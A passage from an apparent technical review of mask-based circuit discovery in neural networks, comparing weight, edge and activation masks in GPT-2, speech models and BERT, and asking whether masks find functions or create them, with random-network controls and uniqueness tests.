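ACDC and EAP kept between 2.45% and 9.9% of the edges. The learned masks had these densities, and removing the subnetworks they found left the accuracies in the last three columns:

| Task | Edges kept, edge mask | Edges kept, both | Weights kept, weight mask | Weights kept, both | Without edge subnetwork | Without weight subnetwork | Without joint subnetwork |
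|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "herself" or "himself" | 6.62% | 3.88% | 3.01% | 1.58% | 49.7% | 50.2% | 49.9% |
| "herself" or "themselves" | 2.78% | 1.94% | 2.79% | 1.36% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 39.2% |
| "this sketch" | 2.27% | 1.92% | 0.28% | 0.19% | 59.3% | 53.0% | 51.7% |
| "those cacti" | 2.46% | 1.68% | 0.26% | 0.24% | 48.0% | 53.6% | 47.2% |
| "those good documentaries" | 7.14% | 5.71% | 0.57% | 0.52% | 47.6% | 49.9% | 45.3% |
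| "this lost foot" | 12.9% | 6.22% | 0.57% | 0.50% | 47.8% | 49.9% | 45.3% |
| Mary and John | 2.97% | 2.03% | 1.87% | 1.79% | 49.9% | 57.5% | 49.2% |
| Facts | 2.97% | 2.91% | 2.83% | 2.77% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The weight mask's large lead over the edge mask on grammar in these figures probably comes from the search rather than from a difference between the two kinds of component. In the 2024 version, Yu and colleagues ran their own method with edges only and averaged 95.5% on grammatical agreement while keeping 2.87% of the edges. The edge results in the newer table average about 72%, with twice as many edges. The weight mask's average hardly changed between the two versions (96.5% and 95.6%). GPT-2 small therefore seems to contain sparse sets of edges that perform well on grammar, which the later edge search did not find.

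A joint mask over weights and edges was best or tied for best in accuracy in every row, but never beat the weight mask by more than two points. The larger gain was in size. For "herself" or "himself", the joint mask kept about half as many weights as the weight mask and 59% as many edges as the edge mask.

The first table gives accuracy on the facts used to train the masks. On other facts of the same 12 kinds, accuracy averages about 72% for edge masks, 73% for weight masks and 78% for joint masks. The joint mask reached 95.6% on which continent a place is in, but only 57.7% on which country or region a city is the capital of. Yu and colleagues explain the lower accuracy on facts not used in training by saying that factual information is more dispersed than grammar, so a mask trained on some facts can miss the weights that store others. This can't be the whole explanation, because an edge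 mask deletes no weights inside the parts it keeps, and edge masks generalised no better. Training may have kept connections that happen to suit the training facts.

### Reading the complement test

All three masks pass the complement test in this comparison, which the loss trained them to do. Yu and colleagues took the test from earlier studies, including Bayazit and colleagues' search for subnetworks critical to particular facts.

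The results for the Mary and John task also differ between versions. In the 2024 version, complement accuracy was 50.0% for the weight mask and 57.5% for the edge mask, and in the 2025 version the two figures are almost exactly reversed. Both are close to the 50% expected from guessing, but they can't be used to judge which mask is more complete.

Scores well below 50% are a different problem, because a network that has lost all information about a choice between two words should be right about half the time. In the 2024 version, removing the subnetwork left an average grammar accuracy of 39.0% for the weight mask, 26.0% for the joint mask and 21.0% for the edge mask. A network that is right 21% of the time may still have the information and be using it backwards, or it may favour one answer on an unbalanced set of examples.

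### Few weights in nearly every part

The masks disagree most about how much of the network a task involves. Yu and colleagues counted the parts that still had some role after masking, where a part is an MLP layer or one of the four pieces of an attention head (queries, keys, values and output):

| Mask | Grammar | Mary and John | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole heads and MLP layers | 38.5% | 83.9% | 86.3% |
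| Weights | 72.7% | 93.6% | 96.4% |
| Edges | 17.2% | 19.0% | 84.4% |
| Weights and edges | 16.9% | 17.3% | 80.8% |

All twelve subnetworks were between 95.5% and 100% accurate. For the Mary and John task, the weight mask kept under 2% of the weights, but these were spread across 94% of the parts, while the edge mask used only 19% of the parts.

The size penalty explains much of the weight mask's wider spread. Once a weight mask has removed nearly all of a head's weights, removing the last few barely lowers the penalty, so there is little pressure in training to remove them. An edge mask is penalized for each connection it keeps and tends to drop whole parts. The joint mask reached 100% accuracy with fewer weights than the weight mask, located in 17% of the parts, so the wider spread wasn't necessary for the task. We should therefore be careful about concluding from a weight mask alone that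 a function is spread throughout a network.

The results were different for facts, where every mask kept at least 80% of the parts, even when training strongly penalized keeping them. Because the masks agreed under such different penalties, this is better evidence that recalling these facts involves most of the network, at least when the remaining parts are set to zero.

Masks on whole heads and MLP layers kept 68% to 73% of the weights, compared with 2% to 4% for weight masks. This is mostly because they can only keep or remove an entire head or layer at once. MLP layers contain two thirds of the maskable weights, so any mask that keeps all of them must keep at least 67% of the weights.

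### Early weights and late edges

The introduction to the 2024 version says that the joint mask keeps attention weights mostly in the lower layers and edges more in the upper ones, but the detailed analysis doesn't quite support this. For facts, Yu and colleagues report that the MLP layers keep substantially more weights than the attention heads do, especially in the lower layers. In the upper layers, most of the edges they count run from MLP layers to attention heads.

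They take this as support for a two-stage account of factual recall, in which early MLP layers retrieve information about the subject and later attention heads move it to where the model uses it. The pattern fits that account, and a weight mask or an edge mask alone would have shown only half of it. But the masks were not trained to separate retrieval from movement, and counting weights and edges by layer does not show what information any of them carries.

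On the Mary and John task, the edge-only version of the search found a circuit that differed from earlier ones. It kept all the MLP layers and more heads in the lower layers than ACDC did, but left out many of the middle and upper heads in ACDC's circuit. When Yu and colleagues removed each circuit's heads one layer at a time, removing those in their own circuit reduced accuracy much more in most layers. They conclude that the accepted circuit misses essential parts.

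The replacement value is a likely cause of the difference between the two circuits. ACDC's usual corrupted prompts preserve the information that all the prompts share, while zeros remove it, so both circuits may be reasonable answers to different questions.

Yu and colleagues also ran the joint search with means instead of zeros. The search again reached 100% on the Mary and John task, with 2.14% of the weights and 2.49% of the edges, so its success didn't depend on using zeros. They report that ACDC stayed at 51.6% with means, but every figure in that row also appears in ACDC's results with zeros, including two from a grammar task. This suggests a copying error, so the comparison is probably weak evidence.

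### The same search in speech models

Wei and colleagues used DiscoGP on two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. These models turn sound into internal representations and do not give answers themselves, so the researchers added a one-layer classifier. The tasks ranged from telling vowels apart to detecting synthetic speech. The results for HuBERT on test data were:

| Task | Full model | Weight mask | Both masks | Masked random network | Weights kept, both | Edges kept, both |
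|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicing | 94.1% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 86.5% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Vowels | 79.8% | 84.9% | 89.2% | 77.3% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Consonants | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 57.4% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| Keywords | 97.8% | 89.2% | 91.4% | 79.7% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Emotions | 63.4% | 62.8% | 63.5% | 58.4% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Synthetic speech | 95% | 93% | 96% | 89% | 0.6% | 2.4% |

Adding the edge mask changed accuracy by at most 4.3 points in either direction in HuBERT. In Wav2Vec 2.0 the largest change was 2.8 points, although the edge mask removed more than 98% of the edges on every task. Similarly, in GPT-2 the two masks together did about as well as the weight mask alone. Once a weight mask has found a sparse set of weights, most of the connections between parts are unnecessary too.

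Some groups of connections do matter. Wei and colleagues tested several ways of cutting residual connections to save memory, and the version that cut the most reduced HuBERT's accuracy on consonants from 79.4% to 8.3%.

The masked models often beat the full ones, most of all in Wav2Vec 2.0, where a weight mask raised accuracy on vowels from 55.3% to 88.4%. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because training a mask is itself a limited kind of adaptation, and because removing noisy weights may help the model generalise.

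Their control experiments help separate the pretrained model's contribution from the mask's. Accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the trained classifier with a fixed random one, so training the classifier contributed little. When they also randomised the speech model, masks could still reach 57% to 89% accuracy in HuBERT. A masked random Wav2Vec 2.0 got 74.3% on vowels, 19 points above the pretrained model without a mask. Pretraining clearly helped on most tasks, but for synthetic speech in Wav2Vec 2.0, the masked random network (89%) did as well as the joint mask on the pretrained one (88.7%).

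These results can show what an edge mask adds to a weight mask. They don't include an edge-only mask, so they can't show what would have been found with an edge mask alone. They also don't include accuracies with the subnetwork removed, so they can't show whether the rest of the model could also do the task.

### How much do two tasks share?

Yu and colleagues used intersection over union to measure the overlap between joint subnetworks for different grammar tasks. Each subnetwork has both an edge mask and a weight mask, so we can compare edge overlap with weight overlap for the same pair of tasks in the same model.

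| Pair of tasks | Overlap in edges | Overlap in weights |
|---|---|---|
| "himself" and "themselves" choices | 18.32% | 0.91% |
| "himself" choice and "this sketch" | 14.86% | 2.69% |
| "themselves" choice and "this sketch" | 16.19% | 1.12% |
| "this sketch" and "those cacti" | 21.07% | 4.72% |
| "this sketch" and "those good documentaries" | 18.46% | 4.96% |
| "this sketch" and "this lost foot" | 18.24% | 6.06% |

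The two pronoun tasks use similar sentences. Their edges overlap more with each other than with those for "this sketch", but their weights overlap less than those of any other pair of tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest that weights store information while edges guide the task, so similar tasks can share edges and still need different stored information.

That may be right, but the size of the components could produce the same result. An edge carries everything one part of the network sends to another, so two tasks can share it while using different signals and different weights at either end. The overlap expected by chance also differs between the two kinds of mask. Two random masks that each keep 3% of the edges would overlap by about 1.5%, so the observed 18% is far above chance. At the densities in the table above, random weight masks for the two pronoun tasks would overlap by about 0.7%,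 not much less than the observed 0.91%.

This comparison is rough. The overlap percentages are the same in both versions of the work even though the densities changed, and the counts of shared weights published with them are not all consistent. It would also help to know how much two masks for the same task overlap. If a network has several ways to do a task, separate runs may pick different weights even for the same task, so a low overlap between tasks would mean little.

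Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, used activation masks to measure overlap. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. This main model was trained in the ordinary way, although Yu and colleagues describe the work as limited to compiled toy models. For each operation, they trained a mask on the individual outputs of the attention and MLP layers and replaced the masked outputs with their means. Each mask was the same at every token position.

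The circuits kept from 13% of the activations (for copying) to 39% (for joining two strings in reverse order). Most pairs of circuits had an intersection over union between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42. Two random masks of their size would overlap by about 0.09.

Each circuit's accuracy on other operations gives a different picture:

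| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 99% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 16% | 1% |
| Echo | 83% | 93% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% | 21% | 1% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Swap | 65% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 94% | 7% |
| Shift | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

Shared units are a poor guide to shared function in these networks. The circuits for reversing and swapping share many units, but the reversing circuit almost never swaps correctly. The circuits for copying a string and repeating it (writing the whole string twice) share fewer units, with an overlap of 0.27, yet the repeating circuit copies correctly 90% of the time.

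Mondorf and colleagues found that 42% to 57% of the copying circuit is also in each of the other circuits, though they describe it as largely contained in them. The overlap is greater than chance would give, but it is weaker evidence that echoing and repeating reuse a copying component than their description suggests.

Csordás and colleagues, using weight masks, found that networks rarely share weights between two additions, even though the operation is the same for both pairs of numbers. The results for string operations suggest more sharing, but they come from a coarser mask and a different network. The string model had to combine its operations, using the same inputs and outputs for all of them, so its task favoured sharing more than the adders' task, which used two separate pairs of numbers. The GPT-2 results at least show that a finer mask can reduce the overlap when the network stays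 the same.

### Joining two subnetworks

If subnetworks are separate modules, keeping everything in either of two masks should give a network that can do both tasks. Yu and colleagues tested this on every pair of their six grammar tasks. Accuracy on each task ranged from 80.3% to 100%, compared with 94.7% to 100% for the separate subnetworks.

The string operations combined less well. Joining the repeating and reversing circuits reduced accuracy on repeating from 86% to 69% and on reversing from 96% to 10%. Joining the swapping and reversing circuits reduced accuracy on swapping from 94% to 60% and on reversing from 96% to 45%.

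Several differences could explain this. The grammar subnetworks were much smaller, and the tasks all required a choice between two words, which is easier than producing a whole string. The replacement values may also matter. Mondorf and colleagues replaced everything outside the union with the first circuit's means, so the second circuit ran with means from a different task. In both examples the second circuit lost more accuracy, but it was the circuit for reversing both times, and reversing may simply be easy to disrupt. Replacing activations with zeros avoids the mismatch between tasks, because zeros are the same for every task.

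The union of the repeating and reversing circuits could also echo 78% of strings, although the repeating circuit alone echoed only 6% and the reversing circuit none. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit moves the activations towards those of another operation the model knows. A simpler possibility is that the union keeps more of a network that could already echo, so adding any similar number of units might have helped. Comparing the union with one circuit plus the same number of randomly chosen units would distinguish the two explanations.

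Masks trained with zeros as replacement values selected notably different units from masks trained with means, even where both circuits were highly faithful. Granularity can't explain the difference, because the network, tasks and components were the same.

### Comparing a mask with other measures

Béna and Goodman also compared masks with methods that involve no mask, using networks of two connected groups, each reading its own digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, depending on whether they had the same parity. The groups therefore needed to exchange only whether a digit was odd or even, and could otherwise specialise in their own digits.

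They turned each measure M, such as the share of a digit's mask that lay in a given group, into a specialisation score,

(M for own digit − M for other digit) / (M for own digit + M for other digit)

A group that contained 80% of the weights selected for its own digit and 20% of those selected for the other would score 0.6.

For the second measure, they retrained a group's output weights to identify each digit. With ordinary output layers, this worked very well even when the group's internal weights were random, because its activity still contained so much of the original image. They therefore forced the activity through only five neurons first. The third measure tested how similar a group's activity was for pairs of inputs that shared one digit.

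The mask measure still detected specialisation when the groups had many more connections between them than the other two measures could tolerate. Since the networks were alike, the difference probably comes from what each method measures. A mask limited to 5% of the weights favours a short route to the answer, and the group that receives a digit usually offers the shortest. That group could also hold plenty of information about the other digit, which would lower its score on the other two measures but need not affect the mask. The mask measure may show where a digit can be identified with the fewest weights, while the others show how exclusively a group deals with that digit.

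### Tests with a known answer

These comparisons would be easier to judge if we knew where the function was. Mondorf and colleagues compiled four of their string operations with Tracr, and their activation masks recovered every neuron in the compiled circuits with perfect faithfulness. Bhaskar and colleagues' edge masks had already recovered other compiled programs. These tests show that the searches work when a network has clean, separate parts, but they don't show which kind of mask to trust in a trained network, where the parts may not be separate.

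Changing a trained network in a known place is closer to the real problem of locating function. ROME and MEMIT edit a fact in a language model by changing some of its MLP weights. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues trained a single binary mask over the edited weights to undo such edits. It reversed 80% of the edits it was trained on and more than 70% of new ones, even though each edit changes the weights differently. They conclude that different edits depend on a common subset of weights.

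This is good evidence that a weight mask can find something that carries over from one edit to another. The experiment is a limited test of location, because the search covered only weights that the researchers knew had been edited. The result may also not apply to facts learned in ordinary training, since the same editing method made all the changes and could have given them a common weakness.

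## Does a mask find a function or create it?

Most mask studies rely on the inference that if a masked network performs a task, the full network must already have contained something that performs it, because a mask can only remove parts of a network. Csordás and colleagues say that a trained mask reveals the module responsible for a task, and Wei and colleagues say that masks on pretrained models can identify circuits that training created.

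Removing parts of a network can create a function that wasn't there before. Suppose four parallel paths multiply an input x by 0.9, −0.4, 0.7 and −1.1, and the output is the sum of the results, 0.1x. No single path computes 0.5x, but the first two together do if the others are removed. The 16 possible masks give 14 different multipliers between −1.5 and 1.6, so choosing a mask sets a weight, as training does, but more coarsely.

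### Masks on random networks

The clearest evidence comes from untrained networks. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and made a mask that kept the weights that ended up largest. Applying this mask to the network's random starting weights raised its accuracy from about 10%, which is no better than guessing, to nearly 40%.

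Zhou and colleagues argue that masking is itself a kind of training. Weights that end up small have often moved towards zero, so setting them to zero moves them in the direction training would have. To test this, they retrained masked networks with different values for the removed weights. The networks generally did better with these weights at zero than at their random starting values. Zeroing only the weights that had moved towards zero did at least as well, while zeroing only those that had moved away did worse than leaving all the removed weights at their starting values.

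They also trained masks directly by gradient descent with the random weights frozen. The table gives each method's test accuracy at its best density.

| Network | Mask based on trained weights | Learned mask | Learned mask with rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
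| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

The masks in the first column keep weights that end up large without changing sign. Rescaling multiplies each layer's remaining weights by the ratio of total weights to kept weights in that layer, so masking with rescaling does slightly more than delete weights. Even without rescaling, learned masks got most of the way to the accuracy of ordinary training.

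Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues extended this to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019). They gave every weight a score and kept the highest-scoring share in each layer. In a random Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and just as accurate. They trained no weights, not even in the first or last layer.

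Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built a translation model by applying a different mask for each layer to the same random weights. With fixed pretrained word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input), it reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark. The layers differed only in their masks, so any difference in what they did came from the masks.

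We can say that a random network "contains" these subnetworks, but only in the sense that a bag of letter tiles contains a sentence.

### Why a large random network is enough

Ramanujan and colleagues explain these results with a counting argument. Let q be the probability that a particular subnetwork happens to perform the task well, and let S be the number of subnetworks. The probability that none of them does is roughly

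(1 − q)^S

If q is one in a trillion, 50 switches give about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ subnetworks, so we should expect over a thousand good ones. The argument treats subnetworks as independent, but they are not, because they share weights.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, prove a version that doesn't need this assumption. Let F be a ReLU network with l layers and suitably bounded weights. Take a random network with 2l layers and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If it is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ it has a masked version G̃ for which

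|G̃(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε

for every input vector x of length at most 1. The width required grows polynomially with the size of F, with 1/ε and with log(1/δ). The masked network needs only a constant factor more weights than F has.

The proof builds each weight of F from two random paths. Suppose F multiplies an input x by 0.6. We look for one hidden unit with an incoming weight near 0.75 and an outgoing weight near 0.8, and another with an incoming weight near −0.8 and an outgoing weight near −0.75. Keeping just these paths gives

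0.8 × ReLU(0.75x) − 0.75 × ReLU(−0.8x) = 0.6 × (ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) = 0.6x

A random unit is unlikely to have suitable weights, but a wide enough layer almost certainly contains some units that do. Selecting such units for every weight in one layer of the target network F reproduces that layer using two random layers. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) describes a later proof for convolutional networks in which the random network is larger than the target by only a logarithmic factor.

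The theorem requires the random network to be much wider than the target, so it does not imply that every language model has a mask for every task. It also doesn't show how to find the mask, and Malach and colleagues show that finding the best one is computationally hard in general. But the image experiments suggest that gradient descent often finds one that is good enough.

Masking whole neurons is less powerful than masking weights. Malach and colleagues show that masking neurons in a random network with one hidden layer is about as powerful as leaving the hidden layer random and training only the output weights. Such a network can't efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron on normally distributed inputs. A neuron mask can only keep or remove random hidden units, while a weight mask can also change what a unit responds to by cutting some of its inputs.

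### Masks as a substitute for fine-tuning

Some researchers use masks to adapt trained networks to new tasks. In *Piggyback* (2018), Mallya and colleagues learned masks that let a network trained on ImageNet perform other tasks. Zhao and colleagues (2020) did the same with language models, as did Radiya-Dixit and Wang in *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020).

Radiya-Dixit and Wang started with every weight switched on. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, performance rose roughly in line with the number of weights the mask removed. Which weights it removed depended on the task, since they were not simply the smallest ones.

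A pretrained model may already have had much of what these tasks require, so the results don't prove that the masks created the abilities. But interpretability researchers use the same procedure to locate functions, so good accuracy after training a mask doesn't show whether the mask located an ability or adapted the network to have it.

### How much a mask can store

A mask with N switches can give at most 2ᴺ different sets of answers on a given set of examples, so a mask with 72 switches can't fit every possible labelling of 73 yes-or-no examples. With one switch per weight, a language model has tens of millions of switches, usually far more than a task has training labels. Switches on units allow far fewer combinations than switches on weights.

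Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, propose counting the mask itself as a set of parameters. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their effective parameter count is

number of weights kept + information the mask contains about the training data

A mask chosen without looking at the data adds nothing to the second term. This measure was derived to explain why good sparse networks are hard to find before training, and the theorem covers networks that fit some of the noise in their data. The point also applies here, because a mask learned from examples can store information about them.

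Density is therefore a poor guide to how freely a mask can be fitted. A mask that keeps 2% of GPT-2 small's 85 million maskable weights leaves only 1.7 million, but specifying which ones can take about 12 million bits. Specifying a mask that keeps half the weights can take up to 85 million bits, the maximum for any mask. These are upper limits, and a mask may learn much less from its data. Still, masks as dense as Kumon and Yanaka's can hold a lot of information from their training data, so it is not very surprising that the masked networks could translate sentences the full network always got wrong.

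### Subnetwork probing

Cao and colleagues tried to measure how much of a result comes from the pretrained network and how much from the search for a mask. Their work belongs to the probing tradition, in which researchers train a small classifier, or probe, on a network's activations. If the probe can identify parts of speech, for example, the activations must contain information about them. But a powerful probe may learn most of the task itself, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the network.

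Subnetwork probing uses a mask instead. Cao and colleagues froze BERT's weights and trained a mask together with a classification head, the final layer that turns BERT's output into answers. The three tasks were tagging parts of speech, parsing (finding which word each word depends on, and how), and recognising names of people, places and organisations.

For comparison, they trained an ordinary probe with one hidden layer, and also fine-tuned all the weights. They repeated everything on two damaged versions of BERT. One had random weights in the encoder, the main stack of layers, but kept its pretrained word embeddings. The other had random weights in both. These results use one switch per neuron:

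| Task | Method | Pretrained | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Parts of speech | Ordinary probe | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Parts of speech | Fine-tuning | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 |
| Parsing | Mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Parsing | Ordinary probe | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Parsing | Fine-tuning | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |
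| Names | Mask | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names | Ordinary probe | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |
| Names | Fine-tuning | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 |

Parsing gives the best evidence that a mask used something BERT had learned. Resetting the encoder lowered the mask's score by more than 32 points, so the mask and head could not make up for the loss of the pretrained layers. They still scored 54.31 with a random encoder, so a similar score on a pretrained model would have shown very little about its encoder.

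For part-of-speech tagging, the encoder added less than 6 points. Cao and colleagues point out that many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the word embeddings are often enough. Even with random embeddings the mask scored 71.53, probably because each word still had its own vector and the head could learn the tags of common words. Tagging is therefore a poor task for finding out what the encoder does, and the small gain doesn't mean that BERT's layers lack grammatical information.

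Resetting the embeddings as well as the encoder lowered the mask's score most for names, from 68.09 to 30.83. Much of what the mask achieved with a random encoder must therefore have come from the pretrained embeddings.

Cao and colleagues conclude that masks are less able than ordinary probes to learn a task by themselves. Their table clearly supports this only for the names task with everything reset, where the mask scored 22 points lower than the probe. In parsing with a random encoder, the two methods scored almost the same. The mask's more consistent advantage is its higher score on the pretrained model, which widens the gap between the pretrained and random networks.

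A stronger size penalty did not reliably prevent masks from working on random networks. With a full reset, increasing the penalty 25-fold cut the name-recognition score from 30.83 to 3.41, but the parsing score rose from 39.84 to 41.43. At 125 times the original penalty, the name-recognition score was higher with a random encoder (57.56) than with the pretrained one (50.67).

Cao and colleagues also compared the methods by complexity, measured as the number of bits needed to write down the probe. A mask needs one bit per switch, and they varied its size from one switch per matrix to one per weight. They counted each parameter of the ordinary probe as either 1 bit or 32 bits, and varied the probe's size by restricting its hidden layer. Masks were more accurate at every level of complexity, even when the ordinary probe's parameters were counted as 1 bit each. The 72-switch masks, at 72 bits,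 did well at tagging and parsing, while the ordinary probe did much worse at around 20,000 bits.

A mask of 72 bits can't store much about a task, which is some evidence that the ability was already in BERT. The evidence is weaker than the bit count suggests, because the count leaves out the classification head that BERT also needs to do the task. For tagging, that head has 768 real-valued weights for every part of speech. The comparison between the two probes is still fair, since both use such a head.

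Cao and colleagues report the reset tests for neuron masks but not for single-weight masks, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Single-weight masks have 768 times as many switches, so they should be much better at creating functions. Wei and colleagues did test single-weight masks on random speech models, and some of those masks still worked well.

The location of the remaining weights provides separate evidence. In pretrained BERT, they were concentrated in particular layers, lowest for tagging, higher for parsing and highest for names. In a random encoder, they were spread evenly across the layers. The search alone therefore doesn't produce this ordering, though it can produce a fair amount of accuracy.

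### Do activation masks avoid the problem?

Activation masks have far fewer switches than weight masks, which should make them less able to create a function. Cao and colleagues' table is a reasonable guide to how much less, because masking all of a neuron's weights is nearly the same as setting its activation to zero. In parsing with a random encoder, neuron masks scored 54.31, compared with 79.10 for training all the weights. The masks therefore created some function, but less than full training would have. Conmy and colleagues also found that activation masks could bring the predictions of a model with scrambled weights closer to those of the original model.

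Learned replacement values add more freedom. Suppose we give each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers one switch and a learned constant to replace its output of 768 numbers. Each constant acts like a trained bias wherever the mask uses it. The mask has only 156 switches, but the constants contain 119,808 learned numbers, so counting only the switches would greatly understate the method's complexity.

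*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when the learned part of a method has almost unlimited freedom. It studies a test of whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher copies part of the network's internal state on one input, inserts it while the network processes another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A learned function, called an alignment map, determines which part of the state corresponds to each variable in the algorithm.

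With nonlinear maps, randomly initialised language models passed this test 100% of the time on the Mary and John task. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm using such maps. Activation masks are far more restricted, so the result doesn't make them meaningless. But an intervention that can learn the task can create the function rather than find it, even if it acts only on activations. They also found that perfect matches required simpler maps as the models were trained further, which suggests that a map's complexity can be more informative than its accuracy.

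### Controls for the power of the search

Repeating the whole search on random networks tests how much the architecture, the mask and any trained head can do together. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a significance test. Run the search on B random networks, let k be the number that score at least as well as the trained one, and compute

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks does as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applied the test to ordinary probes for sentiment in BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random versions of the model.

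A trained network can pass this test without already having the function. Training on other tasks may give it features that a mask can combine in a new way, and a random network has no such features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other comparisons, such as resetting only some layers or using partly trained versions of the model. These make it easier to tell which part of training the result depends on, but they don't fully solve the problem.

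Recent studies use different comparisons, and not all of them test whether a mask creates the function it seems to find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random subgraphs that had the same number of edges in the same trained model. Every circuit beat all 100. This shows that not just any subgraph of that size would perform as well, but the random subgraphs weren't chosen by a search, so the comparison can't show how much the search contributed.

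*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) runs its search on random models, but it looks for readable features in single dimensions, not circuits. None of 175 features reached its threshold in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, while 11 did in a random Mistral 7B. The study attributes the remaining signal to similarities between word embeddings that survive the random layers. Embeddings gave Cao and colleagues' masks a similar advantage.

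Shuffling the labels tests whether a mask can memorise. If a mask can fit shuffled labels on the training examples, fitting the real ones is weak evidence that the network already contained the function. *SNIP* (2018) ran a related experiment, removing 99% of the weights in a digit-reading network and then training the rest. The full network could learn both the true and the shuffled labels, but the smaller one could learn only the true ones. However, this tested how much the remaining weights could learn, not how much a mask could. Even a mask that can't memorise shuffled labels might be able to create a simple, regular function.

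Limiting the number of bits directly restricts memorisation, provided the count includes the head and any learned constants. It is also the best control for distinguishing finding a function from creating one, because a mask with few bits has to rely on what the network already computes.

Testing on unseen inputs is necessary to rule out a mask that has only memorised its training examples. But the masks on random image networks also worked on unseen images, so a mask that passes this test may still have created the function rather than found it.

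The last control is to train the mask to match the original model's outputs instead of the correct answers. Fixing the model's mistakes then doesn't lower the loss, so training is less likely to create an ability the model lacks. This works best when the full model already does the task without any added parts, as GPT-2 small does with Mary and John. We then know the ability exists, and only need to check whether the mask found the mechanism the model uses. The control is harder to apply to a speech model like HuBERT, which produces no answers of its own to match.

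Matching outputs doesn't guarantee that the mask has found the right mechanism. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same search method, including a version of subnetwork probing that masks edges. In one set of comparisons, with resampled replacement values, the circuit whose outputs were closer to the full model's was the worse one in 13.2% of pairs from subnetwork probing and 20.6% of pairs from ACDC. With zeros as the replacement values, the figure for subnetwork probing rose to 42.9%, and choosing the closer match in those pairs lowered performance on held-out data by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

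## Is the part that was found the only one that does the job?

Researchers who call a subnetwork "the circuit" for a task assume that the task has one location in the network. Chen and colleagues call this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis. It combines three claims about the part that a mask selects:

- The part is sufficient if it can do the task with everything else switched off.
- The part is needed if the rest of the network fails at the task.
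- The part is unique if no substantially different part of similar size is also sufficient.

Mask searches test whether a part is sufficient, and the complement test addresses whether it is needed. Neither tests whether it is unique.

A part may also be needed for a task without being specific to it. Removing any large set of parts does some damage, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures the extra accuracy lost compared with removing a random set with the same number and mix of parts. By this measure, circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers were needed for most of the six tasks studied. But removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one way of choosing circuits and 5.4 with another.

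### Two equal paths

Suppose a network answers "yes" when its output is positive, and two identical paths each add x to that output. Half of the inputs are positive. With a penalty of 0.1 for each path kept, the possible masks score as follows:

| Paths kept | Error rate | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Only the first | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only the second | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
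| Neither | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Training the mask keeps one of the two paths at random. The mask marks the other path as unused, even though that path supplies half the output in the intact network. The complement test would reveal the problem in this case, because the network still answers correctly when the selected path is removed.

The test would miss the problem if both paths began with the same edge. Suppose they share that edge and each have ten more of their own. A mask that keeps the shared edge and the rest of the first path is sufficient, and removing those edges also cuts the second path off from the input, so the network fails. The same holds for a mask that keeps the shared edge and the rest of the second path. Both masks look sufficient and necessary, yet they share only one of 21 edges, an overlap of 4.8%.

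### Searching for a different subnetwork

Chen and colleagues found a similar situation in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP with edge masks only and set everything outside the subnetwork to zero. After finding one subnetwork R, they searched again with an extra penalty,

(1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

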